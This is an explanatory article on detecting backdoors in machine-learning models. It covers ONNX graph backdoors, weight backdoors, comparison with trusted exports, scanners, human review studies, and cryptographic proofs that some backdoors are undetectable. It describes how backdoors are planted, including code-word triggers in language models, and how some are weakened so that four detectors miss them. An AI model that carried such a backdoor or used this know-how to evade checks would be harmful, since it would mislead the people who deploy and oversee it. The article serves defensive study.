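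Fine-tuning removed the simple weight backdoors in the table's experiments, but more sophisticated ones are harder to remove. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a weight backdoor that exploits directions a network has already learned for telling categories apart. The study tested it against five defences, including pruning the network, limiting the size of the weights and adding random noise to them. None neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. The paper also conjectures that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

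A graph backdoor is harder to train away than a weight backdoor but easier to find by inspection. Its detector and switch must appear in the graph as operations, and a reader can trace each one, however well the attacker has disguised them. A weight backdoor adds no operations and may slightly change millions of numbers, none of which has a meaning a reader could look up.

### Has anyone found one in real use?

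There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker releasing a model with a working graph backdoor. Security companies have flagged many models, but a flag is much weaker evidence than a confirmed backdoor.

Childress and colleagues say in their survey's introduction that real-world evidence now exists, citing Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues. That count covers issues of every kind, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) doesn't say how many involve graphs. The survey also names SoccerTwos.onnx, a Hugging Face file that Protect AI's scanner flagged for a graph backdoor, but later says that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches in such files.

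According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, which explains this warning, a graph backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Many harmless models also have parallel paths, such as ResNet, which is built around connections that let data skip some layers. In July 2026, a scan reported in Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* marked an NVIDIA repository as "suspicious" because of a parallel path, but that doesn't show that NVIDIA published a backdoor.

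In the Hugging Face discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, a user asked Minish Lab about such a warning on potion-base-8M, a model that turns text into numbers. A developer replied that it was probably a false positive caused by the model's unusual structure, and linked to the code that had produced the ONNX file. The code is useful because anyone can run it and compare the result with the published file.

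Küchler and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models that let one user's data affect another's in the same batch. They found more than 200 and consider the leaks unintended. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which determines how to round numbers while the model is running. If the rounding depends on the whole batch, one user's input can slightly change how another's is rounded.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. A malicious pickle file has to start a program or contact a server to do harm, and other security tools may notice that. A graph backdoor may do nothing until an input contains its trigger, and even then the result can look like an ordinary model error.

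Attackers also have easier options. The fake Privacy Filter needed only a script and a convincing description to install a password stealer. A graph backdoor is useful only if somebody deploys the model, the trigger reaches it and the attacker gains from the wrong answer. It is therefore poorly suited to stealing passwords from strangers, but an attacker could plausibly use it to get past a particular camera, fraud detector or content filter.

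## Checking a graph against a trusted original and testing the model

A user who has a clean version of a model's graph can find a backdoor in the downloaded graph by comparing the two, without knowing what a backdoor looks like. Even untampered exports of the same model rarely match exactly, so most of the work is explaining the differences.

### Getting a trusted original

The quickest way to compare two files is by their hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's bytes. The most common kind, SHA-256, has 64 letters and digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the download has the same SHA-256 hash as the ONNX file the original developer published, the files are identical.

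The hash has to come from the original developer. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for large files, but on a stranger's page it is the hash of the stranger's file. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, since renaming one node in the graph changes the hash.

A digital signature ties hashes to a publisher, who signs with a private key that only they hold. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, provides a tool that signs a list of the hashes of the files in a model's folder, so the check fails if somebody swaps a settings file or a chat template. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer worked on the first stable version, which came out in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Many models on hubs are unsigned, so a missing signature isn't a reason for suspicion.

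A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and the signature would have helped only users who noticed that the name wasn't OpenAI's. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that signing a software package authenticates the package but doesn't verify what the package does to a model's numbers when it runs.

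If the developer has published only source code, the user can export a graph from it for comparison. But they may not need the downloaded graph, because they can load the downloaded weights into the official architecture and use their own export, which excludes any backdoor in the downloaded graph. The comparison is for cases where the user must use the published ONNX file, for instance because no other file contains the weights.

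### Comparing two graphs

1. Export the model from the official code, with the same library version and operator sets as the download. An ONNX file usually records which tool made it, though a publisher can write anything there.
2. Compare the inputs, the outputs and the operator sets.
3. Count how often each operator appears.
4. Follow the connections from the inputs to the outputs. Node names often differ between exports, so the user has to match nodes by operator and position.
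5. Compare the stored constants, first by shape and then by value. Some are in the list of weights and others in nodes of their own, called Constant.
6. Find a reason for every difference, and reject the file if one remains unexplained.

The thermometer model is small enough to compare by hand. Suppose the official code exports it with Gemm, an operator that multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector in one step.

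| Graph | Operators | Nodes | Stored constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted export | Gemm, Relu, Gemm | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless rewrite | MatMul, Add, Relu, MatMul, Add | 5 | 4 |
| Backdoored copy | Gemm, Relu, Gemm, Gather, Equal, Where | 6 | 7 |

Both of the other graphs have more nodes than the trusted export. The extra nodes in the first are easy to explain, because a tool in Microsoft's *ONNX Transformations* splits each Gemm into a MatMul and an Add. The user can confirm this by checking that the MatMuls use the same two matrices as the original Gemms and that the Adds use the same two vectors.

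The last graph has no similar explanation. Gather picks out the first thermometer's reading, Equal compares it with 17.31, and Where replaces the model's result with −1 if they match. The three extra constants are the position of that reading, 17.31 and −1. Someone who didn't understand these operators would still see that the input now goes to two places and that there are more steps after the one that should produce the output.

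Counting operators and constants is not enough, because an attacker can also change the connections between operators. If the second Gemm reads the first Gemm's output instead of Relu's, the operators and constants stay the same, but the alarm never sounds.

### Differences that optimisers introduce

An optimiser rewrites a graph so that it runs faster but gives the same results, and the changes can be large. The table compares an ordinary export of ResNet-18, the image classifier that Langford and colleagues used for their backdoors, with an optimised one.

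| Operator | Trusted export | Optimised file |
|---|---|---|
| Conv | 20 | 20 |
| BatchNormalization | 20 | 0 |
| Relu | 17 | 17 |
| Add | 8 | 8 |
| MaxPool, GlobalAveragePool, Flatten and Gemm | 1 of each | 1 of each |
| All nodes | 69 | 49 |
| Stored constants | 102 | 42 |

The optimiser has removed 20 nodes and 60 constants and changed the weights of every convolution (Conv), and all of this is harmless. Batch normalisation rescales a convolution's result $z$ to $\gamma(z-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$, using four numbers that no longer change once training ends. Since $z$ is just the input multiplied by the weights $w$, a convolution with different weights and an added bias can do both steps at once:

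$$w' = \frac{\gamma w}{\sigma}, \qquad b' = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

With $w = 0.6$, $\gamma = 1.5$, $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the convolution turns an input of 1 into 0.6, and the normalisation turns that into 1.3. The combined version, with $w' = 1.8$ and $b' = -0.5$, also gives 1.3. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes a tool that folds the numbers this way and deletes the normalisation node. A user who suspects folding can apply the formula to the trusted weights and check that the results match the weights and biases in the download, apart from small rounding errors.

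Comparing the total number of nodes would be an unreliable check here. If an attacker added eight nodes to the optimised file, it would have 57, still 12 fewer than the trusted export.

Other harmless differences have their own checks. The first three come from the ONNX Runtime documentation, the fourth from AMD and the last from Microsoft.

| Difference in the download | Harmless explanation | What to check |
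|---|---|---|
| An Identity or Dropout node is missing | Neither changes the values when a finished model runs | The nodes on either side now connect directly |
| An Add after a Conv is missing | The added numbers have become the convolution's bias | The bias contains those numbers |
| A constant has replaced several nodes | Their result never depended on the input, so the optimiser calculated it in advance | The trusted graph gives the same result |
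| One LayerNormalization node has replaced several nodes | The optimiser recognised a standard calculation | The new node has the same settings |
| Some constants are missing | The optimiser removed unused ones and duplicates | Each missing constant was unused or has an identical copy |

It saves work to put both files through the same version of ONNX Runtime with the same settings, save the optimised graphs and compare those. Langford and colleagues also recommend checking the graph after all the optimisations, because that is the version that runs. But the user has to make the reference copy. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the optimised graph depends on the runtime's version, its settings and the hardware, and that there is no public registry of correct optimised graphs.

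To save time with a large graph, it is best to check the two ends first. In ResNet-18, only the first convolution reads the picture and only the last Gemm produces the scores, so any other node connected to the picture or the scores needs an explanation. An attacker who doesn't know the final weights can put a detector only at these ends or, as Langford and colleagues point out, after layers that training doesn't change. But somebody who publishes a finished ONNX file knows all its weights and could put a detector in the middle, so the full comparison is still necessary.

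### What scanners' graph rules look for

A scanner has no trusted original to compare against, so it looks for general patterns. JFrog explains its ONNX-BACKDOOR warning in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, which lists hidden layers that activate only under certain conditions, structures that bypass key computations, and conditional paths that only particular inputs activate. JFrog classes the danger as arising when someone queries the model, not when they load it. Palo Alto Networks' parallel-path rule is equivalent, and Childress and colleagues mention a matching rule for TensorFlow.

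Harmless models contain all of these patterns. A language model compares the positions of words so that it processes each word using only earlier ones. An object detector compares its confidence in each detection with a threshold and discards those that fall below it. In an ONNX graph, either operation can appear as a comparison followed by a Where, as in the thermometer backdoor. Langford and colleagues print the graph of an unmodified YOLOv5 and remark that its lower part looks a lot like a backdoor.

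The two differ in the purpose of the condition. A confidence threshold of 0.25 makes sense in an object detector, but comparing one pixel with an exact colour doesn't. A rule about the shape of the graph can't determine that purpose.

Some of the flagged files on Hugging Face are models that play games. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* reports a suspected graph backdoor in a small model that plays a snowball-throwing game. SoccerTwos, the file that Childress and colleagues mention, plays football. Both games are practice exercises for ML-Agents, a toolkit from the games company Unity, so the suspicious structure probably comes from how the toolkit exports models.

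Palo Alto Networks advises users to look at a flagged graph in Netron or contact the model's creator. The creator may be the attacker, so their assurance is weak evidence unless it comes with something the user can check, such as the export code that the developers of potion-base-8M gave hugging-joe.

A company that runs many models could adopt a stricter rule that Langford and colleagues suggest, and refuse any graph in which several operators without learned weights follow one another, because a precise detector needs such a chain. Some legitimate models also contain these chains, for example to compute an activation function called Mish, so the rule would need an allowlist. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, it would reject some harmless models.

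### How well people find a backdoor by reading

Langford and colleagues tested whether people can spot a graph backdoor without a reference copy. They recruited 11 people from a university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. The participants read Python code in an ordinary programming editor, not ONNX graphs.

First they compared pairs of models, with a minute to read each one, and picked the model they preferred. They knew nothing yet about backdoors. In the six pairs where one model had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored model in 12 of 36 comparisons. Their reasons were mostly coding style, simplicity and familiarity.

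The researchers then explained what graph backdoors do and gave the participants two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious.

| Backdoored model | Times examined | Times somebody found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 11 (37%) |

The paper gives a total of 10, but its rows add up to 11, which also fits its percentage. The 37% is a share of examinations, not people. Childress and colleagues describe it as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed the backdoor, although nearly half the participants were undergraduates.

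Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 examinations of clean models. The code they most often wrongly suspected was a standard passage that downloads trained weights. Even when they found a real backdoor, they had little confidence in the finding about half the time. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal because the group was small.

Two of the backdoors that were hardest to detect show what people overlook. The one in GoogLeNet used only the model's output values, so there was no odd path from the input. The one in Swin Transformer used letters from other alphabets that look like an "x", so several variables looked like one, although the editor highlighted those letters. An exported graph would have made this trick useless, because it records where each value goes regardless of variable names.

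*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* describes a similar study from July 2026 in which participants had more time but did worse. Eleven students, ten of them PhD students, and three people from industry got a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning and five more minutes, one of the 14 found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

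The backdoor changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file. A participant who knew which version was official could have used a program to compare the files and read only the lines that differed. Both studies therefore measure how hard the task is without a trusted original, which is a good reason to get one.

Software may read code better than people do. In January 2024 Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored models to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors, while Google's Bard found many and generally did better than the participants. Bard also flagged harmless parts and sometimes refused to answer. Both chatbots are far behind current models, so the test is a poor guide to what a language model could find now.

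### A corrupted model with an unchanged graph

A model can be corrupt even if its graph matches the trusted original perfectly. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, of the kind people install to speed up training. In one of their attacks, the extension recognises a chosen group of training examples and changes their labels in memory. The model then learns wrong answers for that group, although the data on disk and the training script are unchanged.

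The graphs exported from the attacked and clean models both had 49 nodes, 42 stored constants and a file size of 42.65 MB. Their inputs, outputs and operator sets were also the same. These figures fit the optimised ResNet-18 described above. The attack had changed the values of the weights, which does not affect how much space they take up.

Rahaman and colleagues conclude that viewing the graph in Netron or counting its nodes isn't enough to detect such an attack. Neither check is enough to detect any weight backdoor either. Their extension can also create weight backdoors, by repeating and amplifying the effect of poisoned pictures during training. With one poisoned picture in the training data, the trigger worked more than 97% of the time.

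Comparing the weights with a clean copy would reveal the change, but the victim of this attack has no clean copy, because the corrupted training run produced the only one. Someone who downloads a supposedly unmodified official model can compare its weights with the official ones, and any difference that folding or rounding can't explain is a reason to reject it. If the publisher says they have trained the model further, most of the weights will differ anyway, so the comparison is of little use.

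Another of the attacks uses a malicious TensorRT plugin to change the answers while the model runs. It worked on 94.3% of the pictures with the trigger. The model's file keeps its original hash and its graph is clean, so examining the file can't detect the attack. The user therefore also has to get the runtime and its extensions from a source they trust.

### Testing the model's behaviour

If the weights have no trusted original, the user can still test the model's answers, but even a deliberate search is unlikely to find an exact trigger. Suppose the trigger is a patch of three by three grey pixels, each with one exact value out of 256. The probability that a random picture contains this patch at a given position is $256^{-9}$, or about 2 in 10²². At a million random pictures a second, finding it would take about 150 million years on average. If the trigger worked at any of the 900 possible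 positions in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the search would still take about 170,000 years.

Childress and colleagues discuss two more systematic approaches. One is fuzzing, which generates many varied inputs, often guided by how the program responded to earlier ones. Fuzzing gets no such guidance when the detector requires an exact match, because a patch with eight correct pixels gets the same response as one with none. A less precise detector reacts slightly to near misses, which can guide a search.

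Formal verification tries to prove that a model behaves correctly for every possible input. This is easy for the thermometer model. One of its two hidden values is always zero and the other is the size of the difference between the readings, so $y = |x_1 - x_2| - 3$ for all readings, as the alarm requires. A proof attempt on the backdoored version would fail at 17.31. For the security camera, nobody can write a formula for "contains a person", so there is no complete statement of correct behaviour to prove. Childress and colleagues add that the methods don't scale well and that a compiled graph may differ from the verified one.

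The user may be able to break a trigger without finding it. Suppose a program adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to every pixel before the picture reaches the model. The nine values all stay unchanged with probability $(1/3)^9$, or about 1 in 20,000, and the model's ordinary answers should hardly change. A detector that accepts a range of values would still recognize the trigger. Langford and colleagues tried a stronger version, with small trainable layers before and after the model, and report that it disrupted their backdoors and slightly reduced accuracy. They describe the protection as partial, and the user needs training data to set it up.

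### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

The trace a backdoor leaves in a model's weights is sometimes strong enough to measure. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a tool for image classifiers that reads only the last layer.

In that layer, each possible answer $i$ has its own list of weights $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$. The model turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$ and gives each answer the score

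$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$$

For every picture with the trigger, the attacker's answer, $t$, has to end up with the highest score. Training does this by changing $w_t$ in proportion to $(1 - p)\,f(x)$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives $t$. At the start $p$ is close to zero, so each poisoned picture pushes $w_t$ strongly towards its own features. It also pushes $b_t$ up.

The resulting weights look unusual beside those for the other answers, but not always in the same way. In some of the models Yu and colleagues examined, the average weight for the attacker's answer was too high. In others, only the bias stood out, or the weights had a longer tail of low values. DFBScanner therefore combines several measurements into one score for each answer and compares the scores with those of clean models.

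Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on more than 5,000 backdoored models, with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and flagged 0.95% of clean models. The best older method that needs no data detected less than 65%. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger for each possible answer, takes more than eight days for a model with 250 answers.

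By the same calculation as for pickle scanners, a warning from DFBScanner multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 102, and a clean report multiplies them by about 0.03. If 1 classifier in 10,000 had a backdoor, DFBScanner would still raise about 98 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. It also can't detect a graph backdoor.

Those odds hold only for attackers who don't adapt. Most detection methods look for a strong link between the trigger and the answer the attacker wants, because researchers usually build backdoors that work nearly every time. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) built such backdoors, then weakened the link by training the models further on pictures that contained the trigger but had the correct labels. Afterward the trigger worked only occasionally, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed the same. Four detection methods, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle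 and DeBackdoor, then classified the models as clean.

An unreliable trigger is still useful to an attacker, who can keep a copy of the model and test pictures on it. If the trigger works on 5% of pictures, an attacker who tries it on 100 different pictures has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works, and only needs to submit that one. A defender who knew the trigger and tried it on ten pictures would still have a 60% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

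An attacker whose trigger works on only a few selected pictures can't rely on it for a sticker that has to fool a camera every day. Even without a backdoor, an attacker with a copy of the model can search for small changes to a picture that produce a chosen wrong answer. Riaz and Yu found that this search took fewer steps on their weakened models than on clean ones, so the remaining backdoor makes this attack easier.

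DFBScanner was not one of the four methods they tested. Correctly labelled pictures push the weights for the attacker's answer back towards normal, so the method might weaken DFBScanner's signal too, but this is untested. Yu and colleagues tested many kinds of trigger, but not an attacker who knows how the detector works.

### Language models

DFBScanner doesn't carry over directly to language models. An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, and the attacker wants it to give a particular one. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of words and word fragments at every step, and the attacker may want a whole sentence or a change in behaviour.

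Rahaman and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner for backdoors in language models, on six models that they had trained to answer certain questions with a secret code word. In one example, a model answered "willow" to the question "what word came after the morning light?", which was set in a notebook entry. BAIT gives each model a score and reports a backdoor if the score is 0.85 or above.

| Model | Score with the backdoor | Score of the clean version |
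|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.681 | 0.661 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.791 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.768 | 0.789 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.785 | 0.463 |

BAIT detected none of them, and a lower threshold wouldn't have helped much. A threshold of 0.78 would have caught the two LLaMA models but also flagged a clean Mistral. A single ordinary word gives BAIT very little to detect, so it may do better against backdoors that produce long, fixed replies.

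Another approach is to monitor the model as it runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* presents a detector for models that handle text and images. The detector measures how similar each layer's internal values are to the next layer's, and learns the normal pattern from clean examples. The paper's backdoors disturb this pattern because they add a stored list of numbers to one layer when the trigger appears.

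For Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 requests containing the trigger and 2.6% of normal requests. For BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of requests containing the trigger and 9.93% of normal ones. The detector can also help identify the trigger. For Qwen3-VL, it ranked the trigger word as the main cause of the alarm in 499 of the 500 cases, and removing the top-ranked word stopped the alarm in 491.

Since the detector reacts only when a trigger arrives, it can't show that a model is safe before use. On a server with 10,000 normal requests a day, it would raise about 260 false alarms for Qwen3-VL and nearly 1,000 for BLIP. The researchers tested it only against their own attack. An attacker who knew about the detector might use a smaller change that stayed closer to the normal pattern.

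### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

There are also mathematical limits to what any test can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results under different assumptions.

The first result applies to people who can only give a model inputs and look at its answers. For any classifier, an attacker can make a backdoored version that differs from the original only on inputs containing a valid digital signature. Nobody without the attacker's private key can find even one such input in a realistic amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Somebody who reads the graph could still find the backdoor, because the model needs extra operations to check the signature.

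The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of model, no efficient method can tell a backdoored version from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data. In one kind, called random Fourier features, the program picks part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. A similar proof for simple networks with one random layer relies on the difficulty of another problem, sparse principal component analysis.

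Childress and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even full access to a model may not be enough to detect backdoors reliably. The proofs for full access don't extend to ordinary deep networks, where training adjusts all the layers, so they don't contradict DFBScanner's results. But if their assumptions hold, no detector can be guaranteed to find every weight backdoor in every kind of model.

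The proofs also assume that the defender has only the suspicious model to examine. Someone who has the official weights can compare them with the download number by number and find any differences, even if the changes follow a secret pattern.
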